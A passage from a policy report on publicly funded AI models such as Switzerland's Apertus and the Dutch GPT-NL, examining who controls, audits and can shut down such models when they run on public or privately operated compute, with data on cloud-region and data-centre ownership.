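# Publicly Funded AI Models on Private Compute: What Control Governments Keep

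## What public control means when the machines are private

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which works mainly with text and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies make most foundation models, but several governments have paid for their own, often because they want a model that handles their languages well or do not want to depend on a foreign supplier. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists Singapore's SEA-LION, Switzerland's Apertus and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models among the examples.

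Training and running a publicly funded AI model takes large numbers of accelerators, the chips (usually Nvidia's GPUs) that do the calculations. Some states own a supercomputer full of them, while others rent, often from a foreign company. A model's host is whoever operates the machines it trains or runs on. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses "public compute" for any scheme that spends government funds on access to computing, from a national supercomputer to vouchers for a commercial cloud. The term therefore specifies who funds the computing, but not who can tell the model how to behave, check on it or turn it off.

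### From data to daily use

To build a model, developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, gives roughly this account of the next step, pre-training. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths are called weights. The finished weights are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months and, for the leading models, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Apertus, a much smaller model, needed 4,096.

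Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to users. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for outputs that people prefer and penalise it for others. This stage shapes much of what a citizen would recognise as the model's character, including what it refuses, how it treats a disputed episode in national history and how readily it expresses uncertainty. It takes a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of human labour. Developers then put the model in a larger system with a chat window, search tools and often a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs. The system's behaviour therefore depends partly on software outside the model's weights, and whoever runs the filter can change what users see without retraining the model.

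At release, the developer can keep the weights secret and sell access through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. It can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can also publish the code and the training data (or the means to reconstruct the data), which makes the model fully open, as Apertus is. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. After release comes inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, while the developers continue to monitor and update it.

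How long a model needs machines depends on the stage. Pre-training takes one long run for each new base model, post-training takes a smaller run that recurs with updates, and inference continues as long as the service does. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, an engineer's survey, adds that training is hard to move because thousands of chips must work in lockstep, whereas an operator can replicate inference at several sites as long as they are near users. A government that rents machines can therefore take the weights and leave when a training run ends, if its contract allows, but it still needs someone's machines for every answer the service gives.

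Information on how costs divide between training and inference comes mainly from companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. But OpenAI serves around a billion people, and the split would be quite different for a national model with a few thousand users.

A budget for "one run" has to cover more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Lu and colleagues cite a smaller gap, with development taking 1.2 to 4 times the computing of a model's final run. Their figure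 covers the work on a particular model, while Denain and Wu's covers a company's whole research compute budget. A government that copies a proven recipe, as Lu and colleagues advise, should land nearer the lower estimate, but would still need to pay for more than a single run.

### The layers underneath

An AI answer on a citizen's screen depends on several layers of technology, each of which may have a different owner. The bottom layer is the chips and their low-level software; Nvidia's GPUs, for example, require Nvidia's own CUDA. The chips sit in a data centre, with its servers, cabling, cooling and power supply. The next layer is the cloud software, in particular the control plane, which starts and stops jobs, admits users, manages keys and installs updates. The model's weights are above that, and the application that people use is at the top.

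A government can own nearly all of this, usually with the exception of the chip designs. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that American firms design most advanced chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A government that owns its data centre may also not run the control plane, since it can pay a contractor to operate the centre.

A cloud customer's control depends on what it rents. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards agency's reference text, distinguishes three kinds of service. A customer who rents infrastructure chooses the operating system, storage and programs. A customer who rents a platform controls the programs it puts there and perhaps some settings. A customer who rents finished software controls little beyond a few user preferences. The customer does not control the underlying infrastructure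 in any of these cases, so whoever does can shut the system down.

Mixed ownership is normal. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. India has its own language models and some public computing, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says it still depends on American GPUs and on the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. Singapore pays for SEA-LION but has no cutting-edge AI chips of its own. France backs domestic firms at every layer it can but keeps buying American chips. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty". The term also fits the commercial market, where few products that vendors sell as "sovereign" are fully domestic, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

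### Three powers

Governments usually call this kind of control "sovereignty", but the term is ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of "compute sovereignty", which can refer to the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the firm that supplied the chips. The same data centre can be sovereign in one of these senses and not in the other two. The paper is also cautious about the word "control", because the same control can serve very different aims. That objection is fair when the word is used alone, but much weaker when the writer says what the control consists of.

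Public control is a public body's effective power to direct a model, to audit it, and to decide whether it runs.

Directing a model means deciding how it behaves: which data go into it, what post-training rewards, which standing instructions and filters apply, what users may do with it, and when a new version replaces the old one. It also means preventing others from making those decisions. A ministry that can retune its model but cannot stop the host from adding a filter only partly directs it. This power must also be maintained, since Singh and Sengupta warn that a model that starts out domestic can later acquire foreign dependencies through updates, training on user feedback, and links to outside services.

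Auditing covers both the model and its host. An auditor tests the model's answers, reads the logs, finds out who has had access to the data, and checks whether the machine is running the version the ministry approved.

Control over whether a model runs involves two powers that people tend to confuse. Shutdown authority is the power to stop the model. The other is the power to keep it running when someone else, such as a host, a supplier or a foreign government, wants it stopped. These powers can conflict. Because the weights of Apertus are public, no company can take the model away from Switzerland by withdrawing its own copy, but Switzerland can't take it away from anyone else either.

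The word "effective" matters in that definition. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. For example, a contract may give a government the legal right to inspect logs, but operational sovereignty requires being able to open them when something goes wrong. Operational sovereignty is a concern even for the United States, home of the largest cloud companies. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), under a June 2026 directive called NSPM-11, American national-security agencies are to adapt models from diverse suppliers and preserve operational control over mission systems.

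All of this concerns control by a public body, which is not quite the same as control by the public. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, sets a more demanding standard, which is democratic control with collective decision-making, but it too accepts that the public need not control the whole stack.

A British case shows why the powers need to be considered separately. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, describes how the UK's Department for Business and Trade began to "self-host" open models to "maintain full control over data handling". The models ran on SageMaker, a machine-learning platform from Amazon Web Services, inside a network closed to the public internet, and 15 people took part in the first trial. The department may well have full control over how it handles data, and it chose the models and decides who can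 use them. But the platform is Amazon's, and the term "self-hosted" doesn't settle whether the department could keep the service running if Amazon withdrew the platform.

It is tempting to roll everything into one score. Singh and Sengupta do so for whole countries, with the index

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D, C, M and N stand for a country's capacity in data, compute, models and norms, each between 0 and 1. The weights w reflect the government's priorities and sum to 1. The model term M includes a bonus, θ·D·C, which vanishes if either data or compute is missing, because a country that lacks either will struggle to have much say over models. Exposure to foreign partners is subtracted separately, as a penalty proportional to openness. Adding the terms is a flaw because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A ministry with excellent data and a well-tuned model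 still can't use that model once its host closes the account.

### Buying, licensing, adapting, building

Lu and colleagues, some of whom led or co-led the work on SEA-LION and Apertus, place the ways of getting a model on a scale from buying to building. Cost, required skill and control all increase toward the building end.

Buying access is the quickest option. The ministry sends text to a company's model through an API, pays by the token (a word or part of one) and needs almost no hardware. Its data leave the government's network, and the company decides when the model changes. The big providers replace or retire versions within months to about a year. A ministry that uses the model heavily can instead buy a dedicated instance, which keeps the same version and may run in a government-approved cloud.

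Under a licence to tune, the government pays for a company's base model and does the post-training itself, on its own data. It avoids the costly pre-training but still controls the stage that shapes the model's behaviour.

Adapting an open-weight model works in much the same way, except that the government starts from weights anyone can download. Lu and colleagues count this as building. It takes far less compute than training from scratch. Singapore's team used about 76,000 GPU-hours to adapt Meta's Llama into the 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION. Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, took about 6 million, some eighty times as much. Singapore needed less because Meta had already done the initial training, which took around 6.4 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B alone. But most models labeled "open-source" are only open-weight, so a government inherits training choices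 that it cannot fully inspect.

Building a model from scratch gives a government a say in all of those choices. Switzerland could do this because it already had Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Singapore also began from scratch, partly because the licence of the first Llama barred commercial use. It switched to adapting existing models once more permissive ones appeared and the frontier had moved beyond what a government team could match. The choice between building and adapting therefore depends partly on which models others release. Building doesn't guarantee quality either. New York City spent more than $600,000 on its own legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

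The framework overstates governments' control in one respect. Lu and colleagues write that adapting an open model leaves the government in full control of weights and deployment, and that building a model brings resilience in a crisis because the model can run in isolation. Both claims are true of a government with its own machines, but they also expect some governments to serve their models from a hyperscaler's cloud. The scale from buying to building mostly tracks who shapes the weights, and whose machines run them is a separate choice. A country can build a model from scratch and run it on rented machines, or download a free model and run it on its own.

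### One ministry, four hosts

To separate the two choices, suppose that a ministry of social affairs, in a mid-sized country that designs no advanced chips, wants an AI assistant to answer citizens' questions about benefits and draft letters for caseworkers. It has tuned an open-weight model on the benefit rules and old correspondence, and stored the resulting weights on its own disks without publishing them.

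A government could run the model on its own supercomputer. The state would own the building and the machines, and public employees would operate the control plane, but the chips and their low-level software would come from a foreign supplier.

The ministry could use a domestic private cloud, meaning one owned by a company with its headquarters and shareholders in the country. (Mell and Grance use "private cloud" for a cloud that serves a single organisation, whoever owns it.) The ministry rents servers and loads its model weights onto them, and the company's staff run the control plane.

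It could do the same in a foreign hyperscaler's local region, a group of data centres inside the country's borders. A local subsidiary signs the contract and employs the technicians, but the parent company abroad writes and updates the control plane.

The ministry could instead leave its own model weights unused and buy access to a foreign company's model over the internet. The ministry writes the standing instructions and can attach its benefit rules as reference material. The company keeps the weights and may rent machines from a hyperscaler.

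| | Own supercomputer | Domestic private cloud | Foreign hyperscaler's local region | Foreign company's model over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | Ministry's tuned model | Ministry's tuned model | Ministry's tuned model | Company's own model |
| Where the weights are | Ministry's disks and the state's machines | Ministry's disks and the host's servers | Ministry's disks and the host's servers | Company's servers, or those it rents |
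| Who runs the control plane | Public employees | Domestic company | Hyperscaler | Company or its cloud supplier |
| Who owns the machines | State | Domestic company | Hyperscaler | Company or its cloud supplier |
| Where the machines stand | In the country | In the country | In the country | Wherever the company chooses |
| Who designs the chips | Foreign firm | Foreign firm | Foreign firm | Foreign firm |

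## Counts of who operates and supplies AI data centres

A ministry's options among these four hosts depend on who has built data centres in its country, and with whose chips. Several groups of researchers have counted data centres by builder or chip supplier. Most counted commercial data centres regardless of customer, so their figures measure the market that governments rent from rather than the choices governments have made.

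### Territory, owner and chip

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measures each of the three senses of "compute sovereignty" (territory, the owner's nationality and the chip supplier's nationality) as a separate level. It covers nine cloud companies that together hold about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists them as Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

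They count cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres in one area that customers choose between when renting machines. The same three researchers had developed the method a year earlier in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), when they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six American and Chinese providers and noted which Nvidia chips each region offered. The method is inexpensive and others can repeat it. But a customer can see only which chips a region has, not how many, so a region with few accelerators counts the same as one with many. The cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could give a number. The experts generally agreed that American regions have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere, so a count of regions probably understates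 the American lead.

The newer study found 225 cloud regions at the end of 2024, of which 132 had accelerators. These "AI hubs" were in 33 countries. Hubs in 24 of the countries had chips suited to training, while those in the other nine had only chips suited to inference. A government in one of those nine could serve a finished model from a local hub but would have to train it elsewhere. The United States had 26 hubs, China 22 and the European Union 27, together 57% of the total. Brazil was the only country in South America with a hub, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

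Ownership of the hubs is more concentrated than their locations. US companies operated 87 of the 132 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a New York Times article on the study that the NZ Herald reprinted. US companies ran 63 of their hubs abroad, about 59% of the 106 hubs outside the United States. Hawkins and her co-authors reserve the highest level of sovereignty for countries that have data centres at home and domestic companies to run them. In their data, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify.

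In the 2023 census, Singapore had five regions with GPUs on its territory, more than any country except China and the United States. None belonged to a Singaporean provider, because all six providers in the census were American or Chinese.

Only the United States and China have any accelerators from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the study. Voronoi also says US chipmakers supply more than 95% of the world's accelerators, but the researchers didn't count chips, so this figure is better read as a share of hubs. Even Chinese cloud companies used Nvidia chips in 16 of their 19 foreign hubs.

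The choice of nine large providers affects these results, especially those on ownership. American and Chinese firms ran 126 of the 132 hubs, or 95%. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, applies a similar figure to the whole world, stating that companies from the two countries operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. That claim is too broad, because the census covers only about 70% of the market and the rest includes many small local firms. Hawkins and her co-authors acknowledge that these firms may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

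The census also covers only the "public cloud", which means services open to any paying customer, not government-owned ones. National supercomputers such as Switzerland's Alps therefore don't appear. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that government facilities and companies' private clusters are left out because their operators often publish too little to measure them. The census therefore counts the right thing for a government that wants to rent compute, but it omits the most important machine of a government that owns a supercomputer.

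### Why the operator's nationality matters

A state can claim authority over a data centre on several grounds, and two matter most here. The territorial principle allows it to regulate conduct on its soil or conduct that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to regulate its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that governments and researchers have paid too much attention to territory. A cloud company gives its home state a "jurisdictional hook", a legal ground for claiming authority over something otherwise outside the state's reach. The home state could order the company to keep records of what customers do on its foreign machines, check AI developers' claims about their computing use, or enforce rules against those developers. The United States and China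 already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

If the ministry of social affairs rents from a domestic private cloud, its own state has both the territorial claim and the nationality claim. If the ministry moves the same model to a foreign hyperscaler's local region, its state keeps the territorial claim but the hyperscaler's home state gains one based on nationality, even though the machines may be in the same city as before. Several states can also have claims within one country, as in Malaysia and Singapore, where Amazon and Alibaba are both building data centres.

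Export controls on chips mainly affect what a country can buy next, whereas orders to an operator can affect machines already installed and running. For a government worried about losing a service it already has, the operator's nationality may therefore matter more than the chip designer's.

### What American companies operate abroad

To estimate how common these hooks are, Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries, found some in 123, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. The projects, some of them only planned, include supercomputers and clouds as well as ordinary data centres, and total $360 billion in investment. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

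| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the total value. Their share is higher among projects that sources describe as for AI. Projects in which American companies have any role, including supplying hardware, account for 93% of the AI investment. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed GPUs.

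Projects without a known operator hold 36% of the total value, so US companies could run anywhere from 48% of the total, if none of those operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, US companies run 75% of the value (48/64). The paper also gives the 75%, but the 84% is our own sum from its figures. For AI projects, the same calculation gives US companies 75% of the value with a known operator and at most 81% of the total.

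Richardson and colleagues think 48% may be too low for data centres already in use, since planned projects often have no announced operator. That is plausible, but 75% is probably too high. The researchers started from a list of well-known operators, 22 American or Chinese and four from elsewhere, so they were more likely to miss a small domestic firm than Microsoft. The unidentified projects also seem closer in size to domestic projects than to American ones. They make up 53% of projects but only 36% of value, while American projects make up 18% of projects and 48% of value.

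The paper's estimate that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value also needs a small correction. It adds the American and Chinese shares, but the Chinese share includes data centres that Chinese companies run in China.

Investment is only a proxy for computing capacity, which most projects don't publish. A dollar buys less where construction is expensive or chips have to come from far away, and large buyers get discounts. Many projects didn't disclose an investment figure. Serious setbacks, such as delays or cancellation, had affected 12% of the projects, so some of the investment in the dataset may never produce working machines.

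Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's computing the United States could claim authority over. They start from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, that 54% of world capacity stands on American soil, and add 48% of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The result is 76%, or 80% with the American share for AI projects. With the 84% ceiling in place of the 48%, it would be 93%. But Synergy's figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, while the 48% comes from a sample that also includes supercomputers and small national facilities. The formula combines the two as if they covered the same set of facilities, so 76% is a rough guess.

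Even with a legal claim, a government's ability to obtain data or restrict the use of machines depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation, and agreements with other states, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. Lehdonvirta and colleagues put more weight on territory because a state that applies its laws to machines abroad may struggle to enforce them and may face objections from other governments. This argument is weaker when the parent company runs the control plane from its home country, because the home state can then give its order to people on its own soil, who can carry it out remotely.

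The category of "operator" also includes companies that could do very different things if ordered. The researchers' starting list includes both Amazon Web Services and Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power in data centres. A landlord like Equinix can cut the power to a customer's servers but does not usually manage the software on them, whereas a cloud company can do both.

### Counts since 2024

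Both datasets end in 2024, and governments have announced many more projects since. The OECD has continued the census of cloud regions with software, described in its *AI compute*, that queries seven cloud providers' systems for the chips they offer in each "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region. The software sorts the chips by whether they can train, fine-tune or only run a model, but still does not count them.

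Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) fills that gap with estimates based on chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rent abroad, but they ran 30% of the hubs in the census of cloud regions. The two figures differ partly because Epoch AI includes chips that companies keep for their own use, but a difference this large suggests that the number of hubs is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures do not show which countries the chips are in.

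*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 185 government-backed projects as of June 2026, excluding those of the United States and China. About 59% are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. One reason to treat the 2024 figures with caution is that governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

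More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all these projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the existing model they build on, 14 use Meta's Llama.

However, "partner" is a much looser term than "operator", because it can include companies that supply the machines but don't run them. In Abu Dhabi, the government is the lead sponsor of a $3.54 billion sovereign AI cloud that Oracle, an American company, operates. In Montpellier, a French public computing centre operates an extension to the Adastra supercomputer, and its American partners supply the equipment, with chips from AMD and a system from Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

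The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in June, and about half of the projects added since January had none. Part of the rise may be a real shift towards domestic companies. But a project with only domestic partners can still depend on foreign chips. For example, CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a model that SK Telecom developed under a South Korean government programme and trained on as many as 1,536 Nvidia GPUs.

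## Case studies of models trained on public supercomputers

Several governments have trained their models on national supercomputers, which counts of cloud regions leave out. These projects are a useful comparison for models trained on rented machines, because if a state owns the training machine and still lacks some power over its model, a private training host can't be the cause.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

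EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which ETH Zurich runs. All three institutions depend mainly on public money. In his talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026), one of the project's three leads, also invited companies to fund research or donate as strategic partners.

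CSCS opened its Alps supercomputer in 2024. Training the larger version of Apertus took three months and, at its peak, used more than a third of the machine, which also serves other sciences.

The *Apertus* technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of web text in 1,811 languages, about 40% in languages other than English.

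Their data rules were unusually strict. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away. The team removed the text of every site that had opted out this way as of January 2025, including text crawled years before the owner objected. Schlag puts the loss at 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. The team also filtered out toxic text and personal information. To keep the model from reciting copyrighted passages, they used the "Goldfish" objective, which skips some tokens in each passage so that the model is never trained to reproduce the whole text word for word. In their tests, this suppressed verbatim recall even of passages repeated 128 times in the training data.

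For post-training, the team assembled material in 149 languages and had other developers' open-weight models grade Apertus's answers against a written charter. They released the weights, intermediate versions, training code, evaluation tests and scripts for rebuilding the data, so outsiders can audit each step. The Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. Hugging Face's *Apertus 1.5 8B* page offers a text-only conversion of a newer version. Users there must also accept an acceptable-use policy, but they then get access automatically.

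Owning Alps let the Swiss team make all these choices without a commercial host's permission and train again. It released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, after further training on Alps. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version was trained on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. Both now accept images. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that also makes fully open models, is in a weaker position because it relies on Google and Nvidia for computing, as Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out.

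The publicly owned Alps supercomputer still depends on foreign suppliers for hardware and software. Nvidia designed its chips, CSCS maintains it in close collaboration with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and the Apertus team built its training code on Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Because the chips are already in Lugano, this dependence matters mainly when Switzerland has to replace them.

### Who serves it

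According to Schlag, whoever trains a model decides its values and what it refuses to do, while whoever serves it sees every query, chooses the version, standing instructions and filters, and can switch the service off.

The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service with a free chat website and API, is the official server of Apertus for the general public outside Switzerland. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that the service exists because national supercomputing centres are not equipped to answer the public's questions around the clock. Public AI has separate standing instructions for its Swiss and Singaporean versions and invites the community to decide them. Public AI and its community therefore determine part of what users experience as Apertus's behaviour.

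The service runs mostly on computers owned by other organizations. For its launch month, September 2025, it had more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The donors included public bodies (CSCS, AI Singapore and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure) and companies (Amazon Web Services, Exoscale and Cudo Compute).

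Amazon's part is the best documented. In *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues describe a system in Amazon's Zurich region that keeps users' data under Swiss jurisdiction. Amazon's software checks users' logins, starts and stops copies of the model, filters prohibited topics and stores the data. The 70-billion-parameter version runs on GPUs. The 8-billion-parameter version runs on ordinary Intel processors, so it doesn't depend on Nvidia, though it still depends on American chips. Some users therefore reach a model that Switzerland trained on its own supercomputer through a foreign hyperscaler's local region, the third of the ministry's four hosts. In *Become an Inference Partner*, its call for donors, Public AI had hoped to show that public AI could work "outside the orbit of big tech".

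Swiss users can get Apertus from several companies. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers it to business customers on its own platform (Swisscom, 2025). Microsoft and Infomaniak, a private Swiss cloud company, also sell access.

CSCS now also serves the model, through an inference service for Swiss academics that it launched alongside Apertus 1.5. CSCS doesn't record prompts or answers, and it keeps the data on infrastructure it controls. Users need a research project with an allocation, and their use counts against that allocation. In its documentation, *LLM Inference API Service*, CSCS warns users to expect interruptions because the service runs from a single infrastructure. The service also offers models from Google and from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai, and its instructions for setting up coding agents use Z.ai's model because Apertus is not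 optimised for programming. Public hosts also retire old versions, and CSCS removed the first Apertus models on 21 October 2026, three months after their successor appeared.

Other organisations run their own copies. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus for an in-house translation service, so sensitive government documents don't have to go to a commercial provider, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs it locally to prepare a newsletter on local politics.

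"Public training, private serving" only partly describes Apertus. Researchers and at least one canton can use it without a private host, but members of the public who use the free chat website depend on machines donated by companies and public bodies.

### If a donor withdraws

Public AI relies on donated GPU time and advertising to offer free access, and intends to get stable funding from states and institutions later. Its launch announcement, *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025), also credits grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation. Public AI's *Become a Model Partner* offers model developers a "pilot period with free compute" and encourages them to help find donors. The call for donors mentions a partnership agreement, but no minimum term or notice period.

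The effect of a withdrawal would depend on which donor withdrew. Public AI's software spreads requests over the available clusters, so losing a small one might only make answers slower. Losing Amazon would be more serious, because Public AI would have to replace the login system and the filter and move its users' data. The chat interface and the program that runs the model are open source and would work elsewhere. The model would remain available, because anyone can download the weights and start another service.

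CSCS could probably take over the computing. Supplying 115,000 GPU-hours a month would take about 160 chips running day and night, or 1.5% of Alps. At CSCS's July 2026 rate of 2.69 Swiss francs per node-hour, with four GH200 chips per node, this would cost about 77,000 francs a month, or less than a million a year. That rate may not cover the round-the-clock staff and second site that a public service would also need. Even so, Switzerland seems to have the machines to serve everyone but no public body with the job of doing so.

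The donors appear to have changed since the launch. By summer 2026, Public AI's *Try Apertus* page listed Intel and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany as partners, but no longer listed CSCS separately. CSCS may still be providing machines, because the page still listed Swiss AI, the initiative it belongs to.

### GPT-NL and EuroLLM

The Dutch project, GPT-NL, is smaller and more closed. The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF (the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions) are building the model with a public budget of €13.5 million. They trained it in 2025 on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, according to HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026). Slides by the GPT-NL team (2026) list 88 Nvidia H100 chips and three passes over about 540 billion tokens, each taking about six weeks.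 That is around 290,000 GPU-hours, a few per cent of what Apertus needed.

The Dutch team collected much of its data by agreement instead of from the open web. News publishers, for example, supplied 25 years of articles. These agreements give the public developers a firmer legal footing, but also obligations to the owners of the texts.

Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that five organisations began testing a beta version of GPT-NL in late February 2026, and that the developers planned a commercial release for the second half of the year. The Dutch Interior Ministry leads the current phase, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). At the end of June, the model was still in development and the Dutch national library had just begun to study how it might use the model, according to CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner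 of GPT-NL* (2026).

The European Union and its member states jointly buy supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. Researchers used one of these, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, to train EuroLLM, a family of models that covers all the EU's official languages. Public AI now also helps host EuroLLM, using software that engineers from Amazon and Intel helped build for Apertus.

| | Apertus | GPT-NL | EuroLLM |
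|---|---|---|---|
| Training machine | Alps | Snellius | MareNostrum 5 |
| Machine owner | CSCS, part of ETH Zurich | SURF | EuroHPC |
| Chip vendor | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Commercial release planned, terms unclear | Apache 2.0 |
| Status in 2026 | Version 1.5 released in July | Beta with selected organisations | Released |
| Where inference runs | CSCS, commercial clouds, donated clusters, users' own machines | Pilot installations, host unclear | Public AI's partners, users' own machines |

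All three rely on American chips for training. Serving will become harder as public models grow, because the chips have to hold all of a model's weights in memory. At the usual two bytes per weight, the large Apertus needs 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. In June 2026 a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won a European contest to build an open model with more than 400 billion weights (Monterie, 2026, *Ai-model met ruim 400 miljard parameters wint Europese ai-competitie*). One copy of such a model would need at least ten of these chips, or five with the weights compressed to half the size. Ticino can serve Apertus in-house, but few cantons or ministries could host a model that big.

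### Whether anyone uses them

In *Airbus for AI*, a proposal for a joint public AI company, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) write that publicly funded models are "not actually being used". The usage figures they give are for commercial chatbots. ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market in July 2025, while the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. They also concede that national labs have had "a bit of traction" in the public sector. Tan leads the Public AI service, so he has an interest in arguing that these models need a better route to users. The proposal dates from August 2025, the month before Apertus came out.

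Schlag counted 1.8 million downloads of Apertus by the end of 2025 and more than 2.7 million by May 2026. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, put the total above four million in early September, and Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* put it above six million at the end of October.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a server may fetch the same file every time it restarts, while a company that serves a million people may fetch it only once. Jourdan and colleagues, whose employers all have a stake in Public AI, say the service has had "thousands of active users daily". That figure is modest enough to be believable, and it is tiny compared with the billion or so people who use OpenAI's products.

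ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions using the city of Zurich's official web pages, allows a more direct comparison. Liip, the company that runs it, offers the main version on an OpenAI model and a parallel version on Apertus. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports 3,935 answers from the main version and 1,466 from the Apertus version between January and June 2026. After both versions got new models in late July, each gave about 14 answers a day, which is very few for a city of 450,000 people.

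Liip's automatic scoring rated 59% of the new Apertus version's answers as good, against 87% for the OpenAI version. Some of the gap comes from the search software around Apertus, which ranks old documents above current ones. Some may also come from price, because Apertus costs Liip about four times as much per token and the company therefore gives it half as much source text for each question.

As of 2026, Apertus is in use, but only lightly. GPT-NL has had little chance to gain users because only selected organisations can try it.

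### Why low use weakens control

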